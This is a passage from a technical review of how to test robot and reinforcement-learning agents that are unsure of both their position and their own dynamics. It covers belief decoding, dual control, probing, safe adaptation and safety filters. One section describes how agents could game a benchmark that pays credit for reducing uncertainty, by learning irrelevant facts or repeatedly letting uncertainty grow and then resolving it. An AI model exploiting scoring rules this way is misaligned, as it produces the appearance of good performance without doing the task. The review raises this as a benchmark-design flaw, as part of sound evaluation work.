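Another of their tasks comes close to compound uncertainty. The agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude and does not know which of four directions it is facing. It is therefore unsure of both its position and the effect of the command "forward". Lambrechts and colleagues treat the heading as part of the state, but it stays fixed and determines what each command does, so it also fits the definition of θ used here. Scores rose sharply as the mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, with an overall correlation of 0.60. Some of that correlation may arise because both quantities improve with training.

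The hidden state can hold information that doesn't affect what the agent does. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the task. During training, the networks retained less and less information about them. But with four such variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more information about the irrelevant beliefs than about the relevant ones. To find out whether a policy uses a variable, a tester has to intervene. For example, the tester could take activations from a run with a sound wheel, insert them into a run with a loose one, and check whether the actions change.

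A more practical decoder would be a small network that takes the activations and outputs probabilities for s and θ. The tester can train it on the true values, but its confidence may differ from the agent's. Suppose a distance-only robot always commits to "left and correct" after its distance shrinks. The decoder will learn that this is true only half the time and will output 50% for each explanation, just as it would for an undecided agent. This would hide the overconfidence that the Epistemic Gap is meant to detect. Varying the stakes, as in the test for coupling, can reveal some of that overconfidence, since an overconfident agent will accept bets it should refuse.

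If the hidden state merely stores recent observations, a powerful decoder may infer the loose wheel from them even though the policy never did. Training the same decoder on the activations of an untrained network gives a useful baseline. The tester also has to check the decoder under the faults the benchmark will use. When Lambrechts and colleagues made the agents act more randomly than usual, the hidden states still carried information about the belief, but the amount fell as the randomness increased.

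### Predictions, ensembles and direct questions

The tester can also add a prediction head, an extra output that forecasts the next observation. Scoring the forecasts doesn't require knowing s or θ, but good forecasts don't imply that the agent knows s or θ. After its trial step, the distance-only robot can predict every later distance reading perfectly and still not know how to deliver the parcel.

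Ensembles estimate uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) explains that this disagreement is a good indicator of where the model is wrong when the network predicts states that sensors measure directly. Some safety filters rely on it. But disagreement measures a lack of training data, which is only one source of uncertainty. If five networks all correctly predict a 50% chance of left and a 50% chance of right, their disagreement is zero even though the outcome is uncertain.

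The method also has trouble with latent world models, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how it will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the world model from Dreamer, a widely used system that trains its policy on imagined experience, on four simulated control tasks with five training runs each. They trained five extra networks to predict the next internal state, then selected the ten states in each run where these networks disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. From each of these states, the model imagined 50 steps ahead without new observations. To measure the true error, the researchers decoded the imagined body positions and compared them with those the simulator produced from the same actions.

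The error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting state was familiar. From unfamiliar states, it began high but quickly fell to the same level, even as the imagined body moved further from the real one. In a comparison using 1,000 random starting states per run, the model also systematically overestimated rewards.

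Berger and colleagues suggest that the imagined states drift toward regions the model knows well, where the networks agree whether or not the prediction is correct. Their direct evidence for this comes from two-dimensional plots of the best run on each task, and they describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The gap between error and disagreement is better established. A poor position decoder is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar states when the model kept receiving observations.

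These experiments test only part of compound uncertainty, because the dynamics never changed. They still suggest a serious problem for a benchmark that hides sensors for long periods. An agent relying on its own predictions could become more wrong while its measured uncertainty falls.

A tester can ask a language-based agent for probabilities and score the answers. It is best to question a copy, because the question might prompt the agent to consider an explanation it had overlooked. The answers may also depend little on the evidence. Wang, Gui and colleagues found in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the written reasoning of trained agents can turn into generic templates that depend only weakly on the input. Measures of diversity miss this problem because the text still varies. A tester can check for it by changing the evidence and seeing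 whether the stated probabilities and the agent's actions change accordingly.

### Telling sensor faults from actuator faults

Some researchers try to diagnose the source of a problem from an agent's behaviour, without estimating its belief. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, then froze its policy and ran the arm for 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they added noise either to its observations, as a faulty sensor might, or to its actions, as a faulty motor might. They measured how much information the states, actions and next states carried about one another.

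| Change in mutual information (bits) | Noisy actions | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next state | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| State and action together, with next state | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| State and next state | −0.80 | −1.83 |

Reid and colleagues conclude that researchers can identify the source of the fault from the pattern. Noisy observations reduce all four measures, while noisy actions do not weaken the link between state and action.

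This is weak evidence for a working classifier. The detailed results come from one of four training runs, and there is no statistical analysis across the runs or measure of how often the method would identify the right fault. The largest differences also depend on the severity of the fault. Multiplying the variance of the action noise by ten raised the loss between state and next state from 0.80 to 1.32 bits, so a severe motor fault could resemble a mild sensor fault on that measure.

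The mutual information between state and action would avoid this problem if it really did not fall under motor faults of any size. But it fell by only 0.058 bits under noisy observations, about 2% of the 2.83 bits it had reached by the end of training. Each estimate comes from counting state-action combinations in a window of 2,000 steps. With so little data, this method overstates mutual information by an amount that depends on how many combinations occur. The number of different actions fell from about 150 to 61 in both runs, which could easily shift the estimate by more than 0.058 bits.

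In a larger follow-up, *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) tested detection instead of diagnosis. They applied eight disturbances, one at a time, to 21 agents controlling a simulated running robot, and raised an alarm whenever any of four information measures moved more than three standard deviations from its normal level. This method detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% when they monitored reward in the same way, and its typical detection delay was less than a quarter as long.

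However, Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs, and their rule checks about 120 non-overlapping windows after each disturbance, so some alarms could occur by chance. If a measure's fluctuations were normally distributed, it would cross the limit at least once in 28% of undisturbed runs. With four independent measures, at least one would cross it in 73%. The four measures are related, so the true figure may be lower, but the detection rate means little without a measured false-alarm rate. They leave automatic identification of the fault to future work.

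Neither experiment combined a sensor fault with an actuator fault. On the robot arm, noisy observations reduced every measure that noisy actions reduced, and by more. If both faults occurred together, the pattern could look like a more severe sensor fault, and the tester would miss the actuator fault.

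## Actions taken to find out how the world works

An agent with a poor belief can often improve it by acting. The distance-only robot tried one command to find out which one brought it closer, and it could find out its wiring by driving off to look for a wall. Such probing takes time or reduces reward, so the agent has to judge whether the information is worth the loss.

*Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) traces the study of this trade-off to the control theorist Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960 that a command changes both the state and what the controller can learn about things it cannot observe. Dual control means choosing commands with both effects in mind.

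### Caution and probing

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show the difficulty with a very small system. A controller has to bring a position x to zero, and each command u moves it by bu plus some noise. The cost is x² + u². The true value of b is 2, but the controller's belief about b is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 10. With a noise variance of 0.1 and a start at x = 1, their formulas give these commands:

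| Controller | Command | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Told the true b | −0.40 | 0 |
| Treats its mean estimate as true | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| Allows for its uncertainty | −0.08 | 5.9 |

The second controller uses certainty equivalence. It learns a lot, but only by accident, and its command would have pushed the position from 1 to 2.5 if b had been −3. The third controller is cautious, so it learns little. With a starting variance of 1,000, it would send a command of about −0.001, and the variance would fall only to 990. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, because the controller stops acting and so stops learning.

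The cautious command is still optimal if only one step remains, since the controller can't use anything it learns. With two steps left, the expected cost is lowest when the first command is some distance from zero in either direction, because a larger first command lets the controller learn more and choose a better second one. Probing therefore makes sense only for an agent that plans to use the result.

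Computing such plans exactly is intractable for nearly all systems. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) divides the approximations into two families. Implicit methods approximate the full calculation, so the controller probes when it predicts that learning will be worthwhile. Explicit methods add a rule that encourages probing, such as a bonus for reducing uncertainty.

### Information about the state and about the dynamics

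A robot that turns its camera toward a landmark is probing for its state. A driver who taps the brakes on a wet road is probing for the dynamics. Banerjee and Goan argue that robotics has concentrated on the former, and that a robot with a possible fault needs the latter. They would have it choose the action with the highest expected information gain about θ:

I(θ; o′ | a, b) = H(θ | b) − E[H(θ | b, a, o′)]

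This is the uncertainty about θ under the current belief b, minus the average uncertainty that remains after the agent takes action a and receives the next observation o′.

Probing the state and probing the dynamics depend on each other. In the corridor example, driving forward and reading the noisy position sensor gives the robot only 0.016 bits of information about its wheel. If one landmark shows that the robot starts in the centre and another shows exactly where it stops, the same drive gives 0.19 bits on average, about twelve times as much.

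Seeking information about θ alone can also be a mistake. The distance-only robot's trial step has an expected information gain of zero about its wiring alone, but it provides the one bit about side and wiring together that the robot needs to reach the target. The formula above would give an agent no reason to take the step. Replacing θ with the pair (s, θ) in the formula fixes this case.

Looking only one observation ahead causes a separate problem in the parcel task. As the robot drives away from the target, it learns nothing new from its distance readings until it reaches the point where the wall would be. The gain from each earlier step is zero, so the agent has to evaluate the drive as a whole.

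Banerjee and Goan combine information with the other aims in one objective:

task reward + α × information gain about θ − λ × risk

The weight α rises with the researchers' coefficient κ, and λ sets the penalty for risk. They have not tested an agent that uses this objective. The networks used to compute κ are frozen, so they can't learn from a probe. The researchers suggest adding a second set of networks that keeps learning.

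### What a probe is worth

Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 point for a correct delivery, loses 10 for a wrong one, and scores 0 if it waits. Its two explanations are equally likely, and it can lose 0.1 points for a probe that would tell it which is true. Guessing has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, waiting scores 0, and probing and then delivering correctly scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that maximizes its expected score will therefore probe, even without a bonus for information.

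If the likelier explanation has probability p, guessing has an expected value of 11p − 10. The robot should use the probe only if the penalty for probing is at most 1 minus the value of guessing or waiting, whichever is higher.

| Probability of the likelier explanation | Expected score from guessing | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
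| 99% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 0.989 | 0.011 |

At a price of 0.1, the robot should probe unless it is already more than 99.1% sure.

A probe's value can differ greatly from the amount of information it yields. Starting from even odds, a probe that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits but is worth nothing by itself, because the robot would still do better to wait than to act on the answer. A probe that is right 95% of the time gives 0.71 bits and is worth 0.45 points. Adding a second, independent 90% probe makes the first well worth taking, because when the two agree the robot is almost 99% sure. Together they are worth 0.71 points, before any points deducted for probing.

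### Should a benchmark pay for information?

Banerjee and Goan want benchmarks to credit timely reduction of uncertainty. They think an agent that gives up 5% of its speed to verify a safety constraint should outscore a reckless one that succeeded by luck. In a single episode of the parcel task, ordinary scoring ranks an agent that guesses above a careful one half the time, since a lucky guess earns 1 point and a careful delivery earns 0.9. But over seven episodes, the guesser scores higher less than 1% of the time.

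Rare failures are a better reason to give explicit credit for probing. Suppose guessing is wrong once in 1,000 episodes, and a wrong delivery loses 1,000 points. Guessing then scores about zero per episode on average, while probing still scores 0.9. But in a test of 1,000 episodes, the guesser has a 37% chance of never failing, in which case it scores 1 per episode and outranks the careful agent. Tests on physical robots are usually far shorter, which makes this outcome more likely.

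Agents can earn credit for reducing uncertainty without doing anything useful. If a benchmark awards 0.2 points per bit, an agent gains 0.1 points each time it uses 0.1 points to settle an irrelevant yes-or-no question. If the benchmark awards points for every reduction in uncertainty and deducts none for increases, an agent can also repeatedly let its position estimate become less certain and then look at a landmark to earn more credit. Deducting points for increases stops this cycle because the total credit then depends only on the uncertainty at the start and at the end, but agents can still earn credit for learning irrelevant facts.

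Klenske and Hennig's simulations show how much an information bonus can hurt performance. They compared four controllers over 50 runs of each task. One was given the true parameters, one used certainty equivalence with no deliberate probing, one received a bonus for reducing the variances of its parameters, and one used an approximation to dual control.

| Average cost (lower is better) | Told the parameters | No deliberate probing | Information bonus | Dual control |
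|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step example | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Free period before precise work | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| One relevant parameter, one irrelevant | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Knowledge that fades | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the second task, a cart on an uneven track has to hold still, then has a few steps in which errors aren't penalized, and then has to move precisely. The dual controller did most of its exploring during the unpenalized steps, while the bonus controller explored from the start and was penalized for the resulting errors. In the third task, the cart's route depended on only one of two unknown parameters, but the bonus controller sometimes explored to learn the other. In the fourth, the controllers assumed that the parameters drift, so uncertainty grew back after every test. The bonus controller kept moving the cart off target to test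 a parameter it no longer needed, and its total penalty was about fifty times that of the dual controller.

These figures are stronger evidence against the bonus than for planned probing. Given the spread between runs, dual control clearly beat the controller without deliberate probing only in the task with the free period. Both controllers used the same random seeds, so a paired comparison might show a clearer difference. A smaller bonus would presumably have done less harm, but its designer would have to tune it for every task.

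A tester can get most of the benefit of explicit credit for information without rewarding information itself. The tester knows the candidate explanations and can calculate the ideal posterior, so the benchmark can score each decision by its expected result under that posterior. A guess at even odds then scores −4.5 whether or not it succeeds, while a probe followed by a correct delivery scores 0.9. Luck no longer affects the ranking, and an agent gains nothing by learning facts it doesn't need. However, the tester has to supply credible probabilities and simulate the consequences of each decision under every explanation.

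### Telling a probe from a habit

Banerjee and Goan also want benchmarks to detect diagnostic manoeuvres automatically. How a movement looks is poor evidence that it is diagnostic, because a robot with a loose wheel will swerve even when it isn't testing anything, and a policy may have learned to wiggle at the start of every episode. A tester can learn more by changing the situation and checking whether the supposed probe changes too.

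An agent that is told θ should stop probing for it, although it may still have good reason to check its position. Giving a control agent a random θ, as in the test for coupling, would show whether the extra input itself disturbs the behaviour. Some theoretical controllers also stop probing as they learn. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller that adds a random component to its commands while its data are insufficient, then drops it and practises certainty equivalence. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) solves a related problem in which the controller doesn't know the sign of its own input, like a robot whose wiring may be reversed. In an example in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019), the controller stops exploring after about 20 time steps. Such calculations give testers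 a stopping point to compare with an agent's behaviour, at least for linear systems with visible states.

The tester can also make the result uninformative while leaving the movement and its cost unchanged. In the parcel task, a second wall ten metres to the left of the target would do this, because the robot would hit a wall whichever way it went. An agent that knows about both walls and still makes the trip is following a habit. The tester must tell the agent about the second wall or give it a chance to discover it, because otherwise the trip is still sensible. If the tester instead keeps the single wall and reverses what the robot finds there, the robot should switch the side it delivers to.

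For a finer measure, the tester raises the penalty for probing in steps and compares the penalty at which the agent stops probing with the calculated threshold. At even odds in the parcel task, the agent should accept a penalty of up to 1 point. An agent trained with a bonus of 0.5 points per bit would accept up to 1.5. The agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect the test at even odds, because waiting and probing both have certain results. At 95% confidence, the alternative to probing is a gamble, and an agent that dislikes risk would reasonably accept a penalty of more than 0.55 points.

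The timing of an agent's probes is also worth testing. If the tester moves the free period in Klenske and Hennig's cart task, an agent that plans its probes should move them too.

### Experiments with information-seeking agents

*Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* shows that planning to learn doesn't always help. It compares three methods on a simulated robot pushing a box of unknown mass and friction: certainty equivalence, a full tree search over future beliefs, and a search that needs less computation because it assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. That assumption still allows for caution but removes any benefit from probing, so the performance gap between the two searches shows roughly what probing adds.

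Across 100 trials per condition, the two searches and certainty equivalence did about equally well when random disturbances were small. With larger disturbances, both searches beat certainty equivalence by a wide margin, mostly because they were cautious, and the difference between them was often within the standard error. Probing mattered more when the researchers allowed very light boxes and very low friction, so that the same push could have a much larger effect. The full search then kept its score while the other two methods' scores fell. The formulation allows for noisy sensors, but the researchers left sensor noise out of these tests.

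Targeted probes generally work better than random ones. In a numerical example in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019), random excitation slightly improved later control, but not by enough to offset its cost, and targeted probing had the lowest total cost. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) direct a robot's exploration only at physical parameters that its data can reveal. On navigation and manipulation tasks, they report a 35% improvement in performance from selecting those parameters and 22% from suppressing the influence of the rest. The robot observes its state in their formulation.

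Much of the work on learned agents uses information gain for another purpose, which is to master one unchanging environment faster. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, add a bonus to standard reinforcement learning algorithms. (Banerjee and Goan use the same name for their own objective, which is a different one.) An ensemble of networks predicts the next state and reward, and the bonus is

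Σ log(1 + σⱼ² / σ²)

where σⱼ is the networks' disagreement about the j-th predicted quantity and σ² is the variance of the noise. The algorithm adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically, so that the policy seeks at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself.

Sukhija and colleagues ran every test with five random seeds. Their agent learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. When they penalized large actions, which encourages a learner to do nothing, the standard algorithm struggled on two of three tasks and theirs performed best. It also scored well above its baseline on simulated humanoids controlled from camera images. These results concern training under fixed dynamics, so the agent never has to notice and diagnose a fault.

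Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, come closer to diagnosis by prompting a language model to run small experiments before it plans. In one text-based task, a robot arm adds a constant offset to every command. With Gemini Flash 2.0, their method succeeded 80% of the time and the best alternative 6%, a difference of 74 points that the paper reports as its headline gain. With GPT-4o, the rates were 22% and 12%. The published rates are all multiples of 2%, so there were probably 50 attempts per condition, in which case the GPT-4o difference could be due to chance.

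When Fang and Ke inverted a mobile robot's controls, the method succeeded 46% of the time with Gemini and 44% with GPT-4o, against 18% and 8% for the best alternatives. It did not help when the agent had to rearrange several stacks of blocks without knowing what was in its inventory, scoring 34% with Gemini and 26% with GPT-4o, against 36% and 50%. Fang and Ke present their suite as combining uncertain observations with uncertain dynamics, but each altered task mainly adds one of the two. The arm and mobile robot tasks change the dynamics, and the block task hides part of the state.

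Exploratory actions can do harm, so *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) limits where the agent may explore. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the dynamics and allows only policies whose expected safety cost stays within budget under the worst of those models. Among these, it picks the policy that leads to the situations where the models are least certain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and pursues the task. Frauenknecht and colleagues take the opposite approach, using a filter that steers the agent away from uncertain regions. They report that it cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only cap the expected cost.

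On a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on its average model violated the safety limits. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower. As and colleagues also tested it on navigation from camera images, with a budget of 25 cost units per 1,000-step episode. They first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, without penalizing unsafe behaviour. Afterwards it violated the constraints much less than the competing algorithms did and scored slightly below the best of them. In a sparse-reward version of the cart task, the safety restriction seemed to speed up learning. ActSafe used a million steps, while an unrestricted explorer failed to learn the dynamics well enough in that many but succeeded with 1.25 million.

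Very few of these experiments hide both the state and the dynamics. Klenske and Hennig's cart tasks formally do, since the controller works with unknown parameters and noisy readings. But in the task with the free period, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 while the cart travels 10 units each way, so the cart's position is never very uncertain. In theoretical work, *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) covers controllers that receive only measured outputs of an uncertain system, and describes them as approximate dual controllers.

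The closest case among the learned agents is a supplementary ActSafe experiment. As and colleagues trained the agent for 300,000 steps on a navigation task, then changed the gearing of its motors or the damping of the floor and let it keep learning. Without its pessimism about safety and its specialized optimizer, the agent was not always safe during the transition. Because it worked from images, it had to infer both its state and the new dynamics. But the experiment has no condition in which the agent is told either one, so it can't show whether the agent's exploration separated the two.

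## Staying safe while still adapting

An agent is most likely to do harm just after its dynamics change, while it is still acting on an outdated model. If an agent violates a safety constraint in 20% of the first 10 episodes after a fault and in 1% of the next 990, the expected number of violations is 2 + 9.9 = 11.9. That is an average of only 1.2% over all 1,000 episodes, but about one in six of the violations occurs in the first 10.

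The average also depends on how long the test runs and how often faults arrive. Over 10,000 episodes the same agent averages 1.0%, but if a new fault arrives every 20 episodes it averages 10.5%. An agent with a constant rate of 1.2% would have the same average in the 1,000-episode test, but would be almost nine times safer when faults are that frequent.

### What to record

A tester should count violations separately before the change, during adaptation and afterwards. The length of the adaptation period needs to be fixed in advance, at ten episodes for example, because otherwise the period would never end for an agent that never adapts. One run is too few, since an agent that commits a violation in 20% of episodes has an 11% chance of completing ten episodes without one. Repeating the change 100 times gives 1,000 adaptation episodes and, if the episodes are independent, a standard error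 of about 1.3 percentage points for that violation rate.

Violation counts alone can stop being informative when a violation ends the episode, as it does in many experiments, because each episode then contains at most one. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, then tested them with longer poles. With the longest poles, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode, but the cautious agents kept the pole up for longer. The number of steps before each violation would show this difference. Severity also needs a separate measure, such as the speed of a collision, or how far past the limit the true state went and how long it stayed there.

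Detection time runs from the change to the first sign that the agent has noticed it, such as an alarm or a decoded fault probability above 50%. The tester should report it alongside the rate of false alarms in undisturbed runs. Recovery time runs until violations and task performance return to near their old levels and stay there. The tester should also report how many runs never recover, because an average over only the successful runs would make the agent look better than it is.

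Finally, an agent can avoid most violations by standing still. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) ran Zhang and colleagues' method on two simulated legged robots with a dead joint. The method generally satisfied the constraints but made little progress on the task. Reporting safe completions, violations and timeouts together reveals when an agent avoids violations without completing the task.

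### Safe by its own estimate

The tester has to judge safety violations on the true state, even though the agent can act only on its belief. Suppose a robot starts at a landmark 100 centimetres from a wall, and its wheels carry it 20% further than it assumes. After commanding 50 centimetres, it believes the wall is 50 centimetres away, but it has travelled 60 and has only 40 left. It then commands another 39 centimetres, expecting to stop 11 centimetres short, and hits the wall.

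The robot could do this even with a safety filter, a program that checks each command and replaces any that it predicts to be unsafe. For example, the filter might allow for a position error of 10 centimetres but assume the wheels move the robot exactly as far as commanded. It would then permit any command to move less than 40 centimetres.

| Error | True distance to the wall (cm) | Movement on a 39 cm command (cm) | Result |
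|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 40 | 39 | Stops short |
| Wheels only | 50 | 46.8 | Stops short |
| Both | 40 | 46.8 | Hits the wall |

The filter passes both separate tests but fails the combined one. The two errors occur together because the same wheels cause both. A filter that allows for the error in the wheels but not in the position would permit 50/1.2, or 41.7 centimetres, which also ends in a collision. Allowing for both errors gives a limit of 40/1.2, or 33.3 centimetres.

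Banerjee and Goan warn that worst-case limits are dangerously optimistic if they treat uncertainty about the state and the dynamics as independent, and so strict that the agent can barely act if they compound the two worst cases. Here, however, compounding them shortens the longest permitted command by less than 7 centimetres.

An agent that acts on a belief can at best keep its estimated risk below a limit, so the tester should record that estimate alongside the outcome. Suppose an agent violates the constraint 5% of the time. Its belief or its model is wrong if it accepted only actions it rated at 1% risk, but if it accepted a risk of 5%, its estimates are good and its limit is lax.

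### Limits that tighten with uncertainty

An agent needs a wider safety margin when it is less sure of its situation, so a fixed margin will sometimes be too wide and sometimes too narrow. Banerjee and Goan therefore propose constraints that tighten automatically as coupling rises. Varying the margin is sound, but coupling is the wrong quantity to base it on.

Suppose the robot's position has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the response of its wheels has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres per centimetre of command. For a command of 40 centimetres, the variance of the stopping point is 25 + 16 + 40ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the robot drove forward to its present position, ρ is positive, because wheels that respond more strongly than expected have brought it closer to the wall and will carry it further on the next command. ρ is negative if the robot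 reversed into position, since the same wheels would have taken it further from the wall.

| How the robot got there | ρ | Coupling (nats) | Margin of two standard deviations (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sensor gives its position | 0 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Drove forward | 0.8 | 0.51 | 17.1 |
| Reversed | −0.8 | 0.51 | 6.0 |

The last two robots have the same coupling, but one needs almost three times the margin of the other. The robot that reversed needs less margin than the one with no coupling at all. A limit should therefore be based on the spread of the predicted outcome, which the agent can calculate from its joint belief.

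Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, put a variable margin into a filter called SafeDPA. It uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Before each command, the filter requires that

predicted h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) + ε

If h is the distance to a wall and η is 0.5, the robot may close at most half the remaining distance in one step, minus the margin ε. Xiao and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe when ε exceeds a bound that grows with the error in the learned dynamics model and the error in the estimate of current conditions, such as friction or load, so the margin can shrink as the model improves.

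The bound has no term for an error in the current state. With η at 0.5 and ε at 5 centimetres, the robot with overshooting wheels starts 50 centimetres from the wall, slows down and settles about 10 centimetres away if it measures its distance exactly at every step. If it instead estimates its distance from its own commands, the estimate goes from 50 to 30 to 20 to 15 centimetres. The true distance goes from 40 to 16 to 4, and the third command drives the robot into the wall.

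Setting ε is hard even when the state is visible. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating it from real driving data, but say that finding exact error bounds is a challenging problem in machine learning. A new fault may also cause larger errors than those seen in ordinary driving. The printed bound is flawed because it multiplies the model's error by the sum of the barrier's coefficients. If the coefficients are 1 and −1, that sum is zero, although the error still changes h. Using the largest absolute coefficient instead would fix this.

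### Experiments with a visible state

Early work on safe adaptation let the agent see its state and hid only the environment's properties. CARL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, first trains an ensemble of networks across varied simulated environments, where failures do no damage. In the new environment, it scores each plan by its predicted reward minus a penalty for the predicted chance of catastrophe, and it keeps retraining on the outcomes. The researchers counted catastrophes throughout adaptation, which lasted ten episodes in three of their four tasks, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

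One task was to steer a car around a corner without touching the edge of the road. The training cars were up to 0.1 units wide, and the widest test car was 0.2 units wide. With that car, the other methods hit the edge in nearly every episode. CARL hit it much less often and was the only method to complete the turn, which it did by driving slowly and swinging wide. However, a car's width mainly determines which positions are unsafe, so this task tests uncertainty about the constraint more than about the dynamics.

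Another test, closer to a real fault, used a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot. CARL reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes, while the same kind of planner without caution reached nearly 1,200. A second version of CARL, which judged each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards, reached only 750. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, that version dropped them more often than the planner without caution, so avoiding low rewards did not make it safer there.

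The reported reward was the best achieved in any episode so far. This number can never fall, so it would not show if an agent adapted and then got worse.

MESA, a method from Luo and colleagues, trains a network called a safety critic to estimate the chance of a future violation. If the estimate is too high, a recovery policy takes over from the task policy. The critic first trains on logs from several environments with different dynamics. It then adapts to a small log from the new environment before the agent starts learning the task there. In five simulated tasks where the agent could see the state but not the changed dynamics, MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods. The advantage was largest in the two tasks where a legged robot had a dead joint, and small in two navigation tasks.

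But the charts count violations only from the moment the agent starts learning the task. The log from the new environment came from a robot acting at random, and for the two legged robots it already contained about 2,400 and 11,200 violations in 40,000 steps. Luo and colleagues suggest that accident logs from earlier deployments could supply such data, but for a fault that has just appeared, those logs would not exist until accidents had happened. A benchmark should count these violations against any method that needs the data.

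Banerjee and Goan cite MESA as evidence that violations spike early in adaptation. Luo and colleagues describe a design meant to avoid this, in which the critic starts out pessimistic and becomes less so as the agent gains experience. A tester can check any method for an early spike by plotting violations per episode from the first contact with the new environment, including data collection.

SafeDPA moved the problem to real hardware. Xiao and colleagues trained a model-scale racing car in simulation, then fine-tuned its dynamics model on 0.1% as much real driving data. At 20 commands per second, that is about 17 minutes of driving. The car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, sometimes while dragging a cardboard box or a chair it had never encountered.

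| Safety rate | Box | Chair | No load | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 90% | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 70% | 45% | 34% | 50% |
| Adaptive policy trained with a collision penalty | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

The paper's headline figure, a 300% increase in safety rate, is for the chair. On average, the rate rose from 33% to 88%, an increase of 165%. Much of the gain came from fine-tuning. Oddly, SafeDPA did worst with no load, the condition in which the researchers had collected the fine-tuning data.

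A motion capture system gave the car its position throughout, so the experiment is good evidence about hidden dynamics but no evidence about compound uncertainty. In more recent work, such as *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, the agent adapts without changing its weights. It imagines several trajectories, keeps those that meet a stability condition and uses them as prompts for its next actions.

### A filter that works from camera images

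*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) comes closer to hiding both the state and the dynamics from the agent. A standard way of building safety filters is reachability analysis, which works out from which states a robot can still avoid failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy point out that this analysis typically assumes a perfect representation of the state and a faithful model of the dynamics. Their filter, UNISafe, does the analysis inside a world model that predicts from camera images.

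A world model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action is safe. In one example, the model's training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next frame, so a filter relying on the model would have approved the move. UNISafe therefore treats high disagreement among an ensemble of predictors as a failure in itself and steers the robot away from situations where it occurs.

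The filter gives each plan the value of its worst moment, so a brief peak in disagreement still counts after it fades. This helps with unfamiliar starting states, where Berger and colleagues found that disagreement faded, but not with familiar ones, where disagreement was low from the start.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting conditions.

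| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe, with random noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Ranking the filters by failures alone would put the third one first, even though the arm completed fewer tasks safely with it than with no filter. With the full version of UNISafe, the arm had 21 fewer failures per 100 attempts than with no filter, 14 more safe successes and 7 more timeouts.

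The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold for disagreement. Seo and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out runs to choose a level that ordinary data will rarely exceed. On a simulated car, the resulting filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced recognition of unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced recognition of safe states to 85%.

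The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar data. It does not ensure that the filter will flag unfamiliar situations or prevent every failure, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that no unknown disturbance appears during operation. The arm's cameras gave it only partial information about the state, and its model of the dynamics had gaps, but the dynamics never changed, so UNISafe has not been tested on a change such as a loose wheel.

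### What the safety suites can measure

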